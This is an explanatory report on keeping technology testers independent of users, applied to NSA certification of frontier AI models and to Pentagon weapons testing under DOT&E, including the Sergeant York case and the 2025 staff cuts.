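# Separating the tester from the user in government technology certification

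## What does it mean to separate the tester from the user?

Governments often have one body judge whether a technology is fit for use and a different body use it. In the United States, some version of this arrangement covers weapons, encryption products and medical treatments. For the most advanced AI models, the two roles now overlap at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence and cyber agency. Since June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, has made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA also wants such models for its own work. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), in Defense One, quotes its deputy director as saying in August that "we want access to all the models".

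Whether that combination is a problem depends on what separation is supposed to achieve. This is hard to see because people use the word "certification" for several different functions.

### Six roles

Suppose an army wants a new field radio. Six roles come into it:

- The standard-setter writes down what the radio must do, for example carry clear speech over ten kilometres.
- The tester designs the trials, runs them or evaluates their results.
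- The certifier issues the official judgement that the radio meets the standard.
- The gatekeeper can stop the army from buying or issuing the radio. A gate is a legal rule that blocks purchase, release or use until a test or report is complete.
- The user is the army.
- The developer is the company that makes the radio.

Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US government's standards agency, distinguish testing a product, which only produces information, from deciding whether that information shows the product meets the requirements and from issuing a statement that it does. They reserve the word "certification" for a statement from an organisation independent of both the manufacturer and the user, so by their definition an army cannot certify its own radio, however good its trials are. The American National Standards Institute's *Conformity assessment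 approaches* likewise allows a purchaser to test a product but only a third party to certify it. Governments use the word more loosely, for any official judgement that a technology is good enough. This looser sense is more useful for comparing real arrangements, since the certifier's independence is often in dispute.

One body can hold two or more of the roles, and each pairing pulls in its own direction.

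| One body is both | What it has reason to do |
| --- | --- |
| Developer and tester | Try the radio on flat, dry ground with a fresh battery, and stop once the numbers look good |
| Developer and standard-setter | Write its own antenna design into the standard, which shuts out a rival with a better radio |
| User and standard-setter | Demand an impressive range to get the project funded, then lower the figure when the radio falls short |
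| User and certifier | Read a doubtful result as a pass, because the brigades expect their radios by spring |
| User and gatekeeper | Waive its own rule when the rule becomes inconvenient |
| Standard-setter and tester | Require what its instruments can measure, such as signal strength, and leave out whether a tired soldier can find the right channel |
| Tester and certifier | Overlook the weaknesses of a trial that it designed itself |
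| Certifier and gatekeeper | Hold the radio back, because people will blame it for a bad radio that it approved and will seldom hear of a good one that it delayed |

None of this requires anyone to lie. It is enough that people settle close calls in the direction that suits them.

The bottom row shows an incentive to be too strict, which discussions of independence tend to neglect. A panel of the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, described a similar asymmetry in *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998). The public blames Congress and senior defence officials if a flawed weapon goes ahead, but the military gets the credit if a weapon succeeds, so overseers have reason to be more cautious than the user would be. The panel also quotes government auditors on developers' frustration with "what they perceive as overzealous testers", though a developer's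 complaint is weak evidence that the testers were too strict. In the radio example, an extra year of trials leaves the army using its old radios for longer, but the delay does not affect a tester who never carries either radio.

Users can also be too strict, for instance if the army's engineers would rather build their own radio. Under the World Trade Organization rule that Carnahan and Phelps cite, a country may not assess imports more strictly than it needs to for adequate confidence that they meet its requirements, given the risks if they don't.

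### Conformance tests and operational tests

A conformance test checks a product against a written standard. An engineer testing a radio measures its transmitting power and battery life on a bench and compares the results with the standard. The test does not check whether the standard covers the right things. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of an electrical safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element.

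An operational test puts the product in the hands of the people who will use it, under conditions like those they will face. For weapons, the U.S. Code, in *10 USC 139*, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. In the radio's operational test, an ordinary platoon wearing gloves uses it in a wet forest at night while someone jams the signal. A radio that passed its bench tests can fail here because its buttons are too small for gloved fingers, a problem the standard didn't cover.

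In a conformance test, most of the judgement goes into writing the standard, and two competent laboratories should then get roughly the same numbers, so a compromised standard-setter can do more damage than a compromised laboratory. An operational test leaves much more to the tester, including which forest and platoon to use and what counts as a failure. The National Research Council describes "scoring conferences" in weapons testing, at which six to eight people, including representatives of the programme manager, decide which possible failures to count.

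More data would narrow this discretion, but such data are expensive. The panel works through the example of a missile that should come within lethal range of its target at least 80 percent of the time, with a planned purchase of 1,000. Estimating the true rate to within 5 percentage points, with 90 percent confidence, would take 174 firings by the usual sample-size formula (1.645² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05²), or about 148 after correcting for the limited stock. No military will readily use up 15 percent of its missiles to test them, and more firings are needed if the result has to hold in several kinds of terrain and weather. So the certifier usually has to judge from fewer trials than a statistician would want, which makes the choice of certifier matter more.

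### The user as judge

The case against letting users judge their own purchases rests mostly on how large organisations behave once they have committed to a system. According to the National Research Council panel, programme managers are promoted for moving a system to its next stage, so they have a strong incentive to keep to the schedule and tend to treat defects as things to fix later. Years of development also make a programme harder to stop. The panel knew of only four major systems in twelve years for which many observers considered failure in operational tests a main cause of cancellation. Programmes in serious trouble may have the smallest testing budgets, because development has used up the money.

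Classification also makes it easier for programme staff to hold back bad news, since few outsiders can compare the official account with the data. The panel notes that staff have reason to do this when the news could delay or end the programme. It ranks them as the best-informed people in the process, and legislators and the public as among the worst informed. The panel admits that its portrait is "slightly exaggerated". Its members knew the system, but they argue from incentives and do not measure how often users pass equipment that they should have failed.

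The best argument against separation is that users know things nobody else does. The same panel points out that, besides hardware, an operational test covers the operators, their training and their tactics. The army supplies all three. An outside laboratory may not know that signallers keep the radio under a raincoat, where it overheats.

Distance also has drawbacks. A committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software described them in *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (National Academies Press). The US Air Force had told the committee that the further a checking team is from the developers, the longer its findings take to arrive. Checkers from inside the company already know the system, which saves time and money, but they face pressure from their peers, and a team that works alongside the developers may unconsciously approve the group's mistakes. The committee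 was writing about distance from the developer, but distance from the user probably involves a similar trade-off.

Users also have to rely on the technology that passes. Soldiers whose radio may fail in combat have a stronger reason than any laboratory to want an honest test.

How far a user's stake in working technology keeps its testing honest depends on whether the people who judge the technology are the ones harmed when it fails. In an army, the office that buys a radio is responsible for the schedule, while the platoon has to rely on the radio in the field. If the purchasing office runs the trial, the platoon's stake does little to keep the result honest. Users also have to be able to notice the failure. Soldiers notice a dead radio within minutes, but if an enemy has quietly broken its encryption, the radio may seem to work for years. And if the failure harms people outside the organisation,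 the user has no special reason to give that harm full weight.

Users can have a role in testing and certification without controlling both. ANSI's rule lets the buyer test but requires someone else to issue the certificate. In what the National Academies Press chapter calls the classical form of independent checking, the checkers may even come from the customer's own organisation, provided they report to a part of it that is not directly involved in development.

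### Independence on paper and in practice

Suppose the army moves its radio testers into a separate office with its own director. This separates them on the organisation chart, but little else changes if the radio programme still pays for the trials, lends the staff and chooses which data to hand over.

Political scientists who study regulators call this the difference between formal and de facto independence. According to *The independence of regulatory authorities*, statutes shape an agency's autonomy but do not fully determine it. De facto independence is hard to observe directly, so Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used appointments of chief executives at Western European agencies as a proxy.

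Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that taking part in an AI evaluation does not give anyone authority over it. They call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and access. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

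Government auditors have had to spell out the details. National audit offices endorsed a list of eight principles in 2007, now INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019) (INTOSAI is their international organisation, and an SAI is a "supreme audit institution"). Most of the list carries over to technology testing. With a gate added, practical independence consists of seven things:

- Appointment and removal. The user should not be able to pick a friendly director or dismiss an awkward one. INTOSAI asks for long, fixed terms and a removal process independent of the executive.
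- Budget. The tester needs money that neither the user nor the developer can cut or divert. Authority to order another trial is worth little without the funds to run it.
- Staff. There have to be enough of them, with the right skills, and their next job or their savings should not depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit.
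- Access to data. The tester should see the raw results as well as the programme's summary of them. It also needs its own tools where possible, because, as the National Academies Press chapter warns, a shared tool can mask errors in the product.
- Choice of what to test. This covers the parts of the system, the methods and the timing.
- Power to publish. The tester decides what its report contains and when it comes out. For a secret technology the readers may have to be a legislative committee instead of the public.
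- A gate. Some gates open when the test is finished, whatever the result, and others only when the product passes. The weaker kind still forces the buyer to wait for the evidence.

There is experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the tester. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment in which some plants were instead randomly assigned an auditor. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, had their work randomly re-checked and, in the second year, could earn a bonus for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new rules reported more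 truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot isolate the effect of who paid. The auditors under the old system also depended on the firms they judged, which is closer to a tester depending on a developer than on a user.

No tester is likely to have all seven. INTOSAI concedes that no audit office meets all of its provisions. Strength in one also doesn't make up for weakness in another. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined, evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the resources behind it never had more than partial independence. That finding follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence, but their definition is sensible, because a tester that can plan any trial but needs someone else's continued funding to run it has to consider what the funder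 wants to hear.

The gate is unlike the others, and INTOSAI's list has no equivalent. Audit offices rely instead on reports and on follow-up by legislatures. A gate gives the tester leverage before the money is spent, but that leverage also gives the user and the developer more reason to pressure the tester or to get the rule changed.

### Questions for each case

These distinctions lead to six questions about any testing arrangement:

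- Who holds each of the six roles, and does any body hold more than one?
- Is the test a conformance test or an operational test, and who wrote the standard?
- Which of the seven components does the tester have, and does it have them by law or by custom?
- Is there a gate, what opens it, and who can waive it?
- Who bears the cost of a wrong pass, and who bears the cost of a wrong failure or a long delay?
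- When someone powerful wanted a different answer, what happened to the tester?

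## How are American weapons tested independently of the services that want them?

The American armed services run the operational tests of their own weapons, and a small, independent civilian office in the Pentagon oversees them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads the office, and both go by the initials DOT&E. The office approves the plan for each major test, can send observers, and writes its own evaluation of the results. Congress must receive that evaluation before the weapon goes into full production.

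### Why Congress created the office

Congress set up DOT&E in September 1983, after reports that the officials who oversaw operational testing had a conflict of interest because they belonged to the same community that developed and bought the weapons. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review of the office by Congress's audit agency (now the Government Accountability Office), this led to inadequate testing and new weapons that performed poorly in the field. Conahan (1989), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, counted more than 50 GAO reports on the subject since 1970. In one from 1983, GAO found unrealistic conditions in tests that the services ran jointly. GAO later testified that this may have been partly because the joint programme was under the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, who was responsible for development.

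The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, campaigns for the office. Its *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* traces the law that created the office to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York air-defence gun.

Pentagon officials kept trying to narrow DOT&E's role. In 1993 a Defense Department advisory panel concluded that the office promoted unnecessary oversight, demanded too much detail in reports and left the services too little discretion. The next year the department proposed legislation to reduce the office's scope and authority. GAO testified against the proposals, saying they addressed "perceived rather than documented problems", and Congress did not adopt them.

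The office lost some standing in those years. Until 1993, the statute required the director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Congress removed that provision, and a year later added one that lets the director communicate views to the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary without anyone's approval. That right is useful, but it is weaker than reporting directly to the Secretary.

### From the oversight list to full production

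Most of the procedure comes from two sections of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces section 139, on the office, and PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces section 4171, on the tests. For a large weapon, the steps are these:

1. DOT&E keeps an oversight list. It covers the most expensive programmes, which the law calls major defense acquisition programs, and others that the director chooses to add. The list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).
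2. The service drafts a test plan. Operational testing of a major programme cannot begin until the director has approved the plan in writing, including the money set aside for it. The director also decides how many units the service must buy for the tests.
3. The service's own operational test agency runs the tests. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in jobs that they would also do in combat. A computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. DOT&E may send observers and has access to any records in the department that it considers necessary.
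4. The test agency writes its evaluation, and DOT&E analyses the results separately. The director has to answer two questions. Was the testing adequate? And do the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat? "Effective" concerns whether representative troops can accomplish the mission with it, and "suitable" covers such things as reliability, maintenance and safety.
5. The director's report goes to the Secretary and to the defence committees of Congress. The committees must get precisely the text that the Secretary got. The Secretary may attach comments but cannot edit it.
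6. The department decides whether to move beyond "low-rate initial production", the early batches, to full-rate production. It may not make that decision until the committees have received the report.

Of the six roles, the service fills both user and tester, DOT&E is a second evaluator whose report is the official judgement, and the department's leadership decides on production. That decision is the weaker kind of gate, because production can go ahead once the report arrives, whatever it concludes. People often mistake it for the stronger kind, and even GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) described the law as if production had to wait for a finding that the weapon was effective and suitable. But the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the M1A2 tank, the Joint STARS surveillance aircraft and the C-17 transport after DOT&E had reported that none of the three had been shown to be both effective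 and suitable.

This check also comes late, since a service can buy early batches of a weapon before the operational test. The department can also send a weapon into use before the production decision, in which case the director must report as soon as practicable afterwards. The director's authority becomes doubtful once full-rate production has begun. When GAO reviewed the office in 1997, the services argued that DOT&E could monitor follow-on tests of their repairs but had no power to approve the test plans. The director also didn't have to report the results of those tests to Congress in the same detail, so the committees could get a full account of a weapon's faults without ever getting a comparable account of whether the repairs worked.

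The office's independence has a similar limit. The statute makes DOT&E independent of acquisition officials, but the office remains part of the Secretary's staff, in the department that uses the weapons. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at will, though he must tell both houses why. Each weapon's programme pays for its own tests, so every extra trial leaves the programme manager less money for other things. An amendment of December 2025 requires the Secretary to request a sufficient budget for the office. The same act added a duty to the top of the director's list, to ensure that testing supports "the objectives of the defense acquisition system".

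Section 218 of that act, which appears in the notes to section 4171, also lets the Secretary place programmes on an "alternative test and evaluation pathway". New programmes for software and related hardware qualify without being designated. Programmes on the pathway are exempt from the initial operational test, so their production does not have to wait for it. DOT&E still evaluates the programmes and keeps unrestricted access to the raw data, but it may not require anyone to get a plan approved in advance. GAO found in 1997 that the services cooperated with the office primarily because it had to approve their plans.

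Other fast-track and classified programmes can fall outside the definition of a major programme. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), written after large staff cuts at DOT&E in 2025, raises the question of whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

### The Sergeant York

The Sergeant York was a pair of 40-millimetre guns, aimed by radar and computer, on a tank chassis. The Army wanted it to protect front-line troops from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft, and planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion. To have the first in service within six and a half years, it scheduled less testing than usual before production.

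The contract with the manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, made it harder to slow the program down. It gave the Army three yearly options to buy guns at a fixed price, and each depended on a calendar date instead of a demonstration that the gun worked. GAO pointed out in 1986 that this pressured officials to go ahead despite technical problems, because they could lose a favourable price by waiting. The Army took up the first two options, for 146 guns, at target prices of $350.1 million and $438.5 million.

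GAO testified that a check test begun in November 1981 had already indicated that faults found during the competition for the contract were still there. Defects in the prototype also led to the cancellation of a seven-month reliability test. In September 1984 the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, deferred further production until he had seen the results of new tests.

The Army ran two sets of tests. The first, which ended in May 1985, checked whether the gun met the contract's specifications. The gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 tested, or 87 percent. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including one on detecting targets.

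The second set of tests, completed in June, was the first attempt to assess the gun on a realistic battlefield. The Army concluded that the gun had performed significantly better than the weapon it would replace. DOT&E judged it only marginally better than other available weapons, ineffective at air defence, and out of action too often to be suitable for combat. Weinberger accepted DOT&E's evaluation and cancelled the programme on 27 August, after 64 guns had been delivered. By then the Army had spent $1.8 billion on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985).

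Ford replied that the gun had met the Army's contractual specifications, and much of the oversight had been meant to check that. Time reported that Congress had made further money conditional on Weinberger's certifying that the gun "meets or exceeds the performance specifications of its contract". Ford's warranty also covered the specifications but not performance in operational tests. If everyone had stopped at the conformance test, the argument would have been about how to fix 22 items.

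The Army had a reasonable complaint about the operational test. Stars and Stripes (1985) reported its view that Soviet helicopter pilots could not hit targets from six kilometres away in a real battle, especially under Europe's clouds and among its hills. Pentagon officials overruled the Army and let pilots playing the Russians hover up to six kilometres away in the final test. From there, the pilots destroyed the forces that the gun was supposed to protect. Weinberger gave the gun's failure to hit distant helicopters as one of his main reasons for cancelling it, so the choice of scenario probably mattered a good deal, but it does not explain why the gun was so often out of action.

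DOT&E deserves only part of the credit for the cancellation. It gave Weinberger an official assessment of the test that differed from the Army's. The 1983 law's gate played no part, because the Army had decided to produce the gun before the law passed. Weinberger also had political reasons, since a congressional aide told Time that canceling the gun was vital to Weinberger's standing in Congress. According to the Los Angeles Times, he acknowledged overruling many advisers he trusted.

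### The Bradley and live-fire testing

The dispute over the Bradley, an armoured infantry carrier, was about how to find out what happens to the people inside when a shell hits it. Some wanted "full-up" live-fire tests, in which testers fire real munitions at a complete vehicle loaded for battle. Others wanted to rely more on computer models.

Both sides had a case. A full-up shot can wreck an expensive vehicle and shows the effect of only one hit in one place, while a model can cover thousands of hits for little money. But a model includes only the effects its makers thought of, and much of the danger to a crew comes from fuel and ammunition catching fire or exploding inside the vehicle. Leaving out the fuel and ammunition makes a test cheaper and the vehicle look safer. In its 1989 testimony, GAO recalled that the dispute between the two sides, a shortage of targets and limited technical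 ability to do full-up tests had slowed the Pentagon's live-fire programme.

In October 1986, after what POGO calls unrealistic survivability tests of the Bradley, Congress made full-up testing the default. Under the law, now section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, testers must fire at the vehicle with the kinds of munitions it is likely to face. The vehicle must be "configured for combat", which the law defines as loaded with all the dangerous materials, including flammables and explosives, that it would normally carry. Testers must give primary emphasis to potential casualties among the users. The tests must come early enough for the designers to correct any faults, and full-rate production cannot begin until the tests are complete and Congress has received a report.

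The definition of "configured for combat" matters most here because, without it, a service could have met a live-fire testing requirement by shooting at a vehicle with empty fuel tanks. Congress set this standard itself because it did not trust the tester to decide how to configure the vehicle.

Those who preferred models did get an exception, which lets the Secretary waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Secretary must then explain how the department will evaluate the weapon instead. Since 1994 the Secretary has also been able to make a similar certification and replace full-up tests with shots at components, combined with modelling and combat data. The President can suspend all of section 4172 in time of war or mobilisation. DOT&E has been responsible for overseeing live-fire testing only since 1994. Section 4172 requires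 the Secretary to report to Congress, but the report does not have to include the director's own words.

### What difference does the office make?

GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), which summarizes a review of six weapons, found that the office had some effect on testing but minimal effect on major production decisions. The full review, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988), reported that the tests still tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to prove in combat.

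GAO's 1997 review was more favourable. Two senators had asked for it because the Pentagon was again proposing changes to the office, this time to make weapons cheaper and faster to field. GAO picked 13 weapons to cover the main services, different stages of development, and new and modified designs. It reviewed each weapon's testing and interviewed more than three dozen responsible officials and analysts. The table counts the weapons for which GAO recorded each kind of effect.

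| Effect of DOT&E's oversight | Weapons (of 13) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More testing | 8 | A mass parachute drop from C-17s, which showed that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could collapse parachutes |
| More realistic tests | 9 | Radar aircraft flown by typical crews, without the engineers who had worked on the development flights |
| Better data or analysis | 7 | A jammer tried against the type of missile that had shot down an American F-16 over Bosnia |
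| A conclusion different from the service's | 5 | The M1A2 tank, which the Army had judged suitable |
| Follow-on tests | 6 | Further trials of Joint STARS, which had met 18 of its 71 performance criteria |

A small change in testing exposed a design flaw in the Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile. DOT&E required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube when the gunner pulled the trigger, because of a badly designed wiring harness. The Army redesigned the part.

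DOT&E's criticism of the M1A2 tank proved correct but did not stop production. In the first operational test, in 1993, the tank's turret moved without a command and its machine gun fired by accident. The Army's testers still called the tank suitable and considered more testing unnecessary, while DOT&E called it unreliable and unsafe. The Pentagon approved full-rate production anyway, but a letter from the Secretary that accompanied DOT&E's report to Congress required follow-on tests. The same faults appeared in 1995, and the Army suspended the trials. After more design changes, testing resumed in July 1996 and the safety problems did not recur.

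Some disagreements were about wording. When hills blocked Joint STARS's view, the Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report", but DOT&E objected that the aircraft had not been able to see anything.

The office may also have made the services' own testers more independent. Several told GAO that they found it easier to take positions unpopular with the programme managers when DOT&E separately supported them. The testers frequently complained that DOT&E demanded too many tests, but nearly all wanted it to exist. DOT&E's own staff also felt pressure, and one described being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people who were trying to reach consensus. In fiscal 1997 the office had 41 authorised staff for 219 programmes.

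### Does testing delay weapons?

The services told GAO that many of the extra tests were unnecessary for judging the weapon, or unrealistic given the ranges, targets and money available. They had a point about incentives, since DOT&E is responsible only for testing performance, not for cost or schedule. Some of the extra tests also found no problems. After more than 50 design changes to the Javelin, DOT&E insisted on another operational test before full-rate production, though the Army thought its technical tests were enough. The weapon passed, so the Army gained only more confidence in it.

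GAO concluded that the two sides disagreed about how much risk to accept, and that the extra tests consistently reduced uncertainty before the department committed to full production. It did not total the cost of the tests or compare it with the cost of repairing weapons later.

There is also some evidence that programmes run late for reasons other than testing. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 1996 that four of 15 systems had not been ready for their operational tests, because the start dates had been set by calendar. In such cases, the test exposes an existing delay. The Sergeant York had less early testing than normal and still fell far behind. When it was cancelled, the Army expected it to enter service ten years after the programme began. GAO blamed immature prototypes and a shortage of test results. Without those results, officials could not support their budget requests,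 and the programme lost funding. Seven other major Army weapons had taken an average of 12 years, so the accelerated approach may have saved some time, but GAO could not separate its effects from those of the gun's technical problems.

A later GAO study found that operational testing does not cause significant delays, according to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*. POGO was arguing against a proposal, much of it written by industry, to make the director consider cost and schedule before requiring more realistic tests.

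Neither this study nor the 1997 review can show what would have happened without DOT&E. GAO chose its 13 cases by hand and had no similar weapons outside the office's oversight to compare them with. Where DOT&E changed nothing, it might have been useless, or the service might have written a better plan because it knew DOT&E would read it. GAO called this deterrent effect "unquantifiable". The office may also get credit for things that would have happened anyway. For example, the Army's own test agency wanted the trial that exposed the Javelin's faulty wiring, and DOT&E supported the agency against the programme manager.

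In studies of delay, the cause of a delay can also be ambiguous. If a test reveals a defect that takes a year to repair, an auditor can attribute the year to the defect or to the test, since without the test the weapon might have arrived on time with the defect still in it.

A former senior defence official quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* thought a smaller DOT&E was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services do robust testing of their own. The M1A2 tank is a counterexample, at least for the 1990s.

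Weapons on the alternative pathway will skip the initial operational test, so they may eventually allow something closer to a comparison with weapons that go through it. The 2025 act requires a report to Congress within three years on whether the pathway speeds up delivery and improves performance. But the Secretary of Defense writes that report and chooses many of the programmes on the pathway.

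## What did the cuts of 2025 do to the Pentagon's testing office?

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, to cut its staff by more than half. He also ended its contractor support and replaced its acting head. The director still had to approve test plans and report to Congress before full production, because only Congress could change those duties. But far fewer people remained to do the work, and within three months the office had dropped more than a third of the weapons on its oversight list.

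### The order

Hegseth gave the order in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). It limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, with no more than one senior executive. Press accounts put the total at 45 or 46, depending on whether they count the executive among the 30 civilians. Everyone else was to receive a layoff notice within seven days, and the senior executives went on leave immediately.

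Contractor support had to end within the same seven days. The office could ask for some of it back after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, replaced Raymond O'Toole, who had been acting director since January, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth could appoint an acting director by memo, without the Senate's consent. He chose an official from one of the services that the office checks, though Quade's job there was in testing.

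The loss of the contractors may have mattered as much as the layoffs. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre that the Pentagon funds, supplied the office with technical analysis and managed its test data. IDA's president told employees he had received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for DOT&E, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. Hegseth projected savings of more than $300 million a year, from a budget that CBS put at roughly $377 million. Salaries for about a hundred people would make up a small part of those savings, so most had to come from contracts and other outside spending.

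### Duplication, speed or Golden Dome?

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, but he did not say which functions he meant. DOT&E does duplicate some of the services' work, but Congress created it to provide a second evaluation, so that duplication can't be non-statutory. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the armed services committees, complained that the department had refused to give Congress any analysis behind the cuts.

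The evidence that Hegseth wanted speed is stronger. In November 2025 he announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying and told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Military Times reported. The argument is that troops also face danger while they wait for a better weapon. Testing can prolong that danger by causing delays, but the argument doesn't show that DOT&E caused much of the waiting.

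Several anonymous sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said that the cuts were partly a response to DOT&E's decision to put Golden Dome on its oversight list. Golden Dome is the Trump administration's planned missile shield, with an estimated cost of $175 billion. The sources also described long-standing tensions between the office and the military services, and a climate that favoured quick successes. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "politically motivated interference".

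The memo, its stated reasons and the staff cuts are on record. The retaliation claim rests on the anonymous sources and on timing. Warren and Norcross cited press reports when they repeated it in their October letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

If the claim is true, Hegseth punished the office for something the law probably required. According to Albon, oversight is mandatory above $525 million in research and development, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion in procurement. Golden Dome as a whole far exceeds both thresholds, although the department could argue that they apply to each of its parts separately. In August 2025 Quade told Warren that DOT&E would work with "relevant stakeholders" to determine the right level of oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). That left open whether Golden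 Dome would get the full procedure.

### How many people did the office lose?

Published figures for the staff before the cuts range from 94 to 126. The lowest comes from a defence official who counted 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. The highest is GAO's number of authorised civilian posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of them were filled. CBS reported 118 civilian employees without explaining the count. Some of the disagreement may come from the services' civilian employees who worked at DOT&E, since Hegseth's memo sent them back to their services.

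The office lost about half its people by the first count, and 76 percent of its civilian posts by GAO's count. Warren's figure of 74 percent is close to what CBS's number would give.

Some posts came back. DOT&E sent out six rounds of layoff notices between June and October, and in November a stopgap spending law paused layoffs across the government. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorised civilian posts, which GAO breaks down by unit:

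| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first column adds up to 89. The other 37 posts may have belonged to units that the reorganisation abolished. Cyber and space recovered most of their posts, while land warfare still had about a quarter of its earlier posts.

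The office was about this small in 1997, when GAO found that it improved many tests, which is some evidence that 45 civilians can do useful work. But an office that suddenly loses most of its specialists is worse off than one that was always small, and many weapons now depend on software that must be retested as it changes.

### Which weapons came off the list?

On 5 August 2025 Quade sent Warren an oversight list with 251 programmes. Two days later DOT&E posted a shorter list dated 31 July, before Quade's reply. Warren and Norcross said this raised concerns that the reply had been "purposely inaccurate". The dates look bad, but an office in the middle of layoffs could also have sent an old list by mistake.

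Several sources have counted the reduction. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* looked at the programmes marked for operational testing, while GAO used DOT&E's totals by fiscal year.

| Who counted | Before | After | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warren and Norcross, comparing the two lists | 251 | 157 | 94 |
| POGO, programmes marked for operational testing | 251 | 152 | 99 |
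| GAO, fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 | 265 | 173 | 92 |

GAO's totals are probably higher because they include programmes that DOT&E follows only for live-fire testing. The lawmakers' letter gives both 94 and 99 without explaining the difference. Breaking Defense described 173 as the size of the list before the removals, but GAO's table shows that it is the size afterwards.

GAO found that some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, been cancelled or merged. The worrying removals are those where DOT&E decided that its oversight was no longer necessary.

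The Army's new XM7 rifle, for example, lost operational oversight and kept only live-fire testing. DOT&E's annual report had found that the rifle, with its computerised sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. Shooting at targets measures the rifle's lethality but does not show whether a squad fights better with it, especially when each soldier would carry 140 rounds instead of 210, as POGO notes.

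The Army's planned successor to some of its Black Hawk helicopters also came off the list, while the Army was trying to speed up the programme. Four missile-warning and tracking programmes that Warren and Norcross thought could become part of Golden Dome came off too. Their removal fits the suspicion about Golden Dome but doesn't prove it, because the department had not said which systems the shield would include.

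### What GAO found in June 2026

A Senate committee asked GAO to review the reorganisation. From January to June 2026, GAO's auditors compared staffing records, read documents from IDA and interviewed officials at DOT&E, in the Deputy Secretary's office and at the agency that handles Pentagon personnel. Much of the evidence about the effects of the cuts came from DOT&E's "action officers", who each oversee particular weapons. They know the work first-hand, but they also have reason to emphasise the harm from the cuts.

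The loss of access to test data is the easiest effect to verify. IDA ran the central data store, and when its contract stopped, the action officers could not use it for about two months. DOT&E still had a legal right to the records, but it had no repository of its own, so the right was of little use until the contractor's service resumed.

The officers also told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reported particular gaps in electronic warfare. Reductions in secure office space made classified programmes harder to oversee. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

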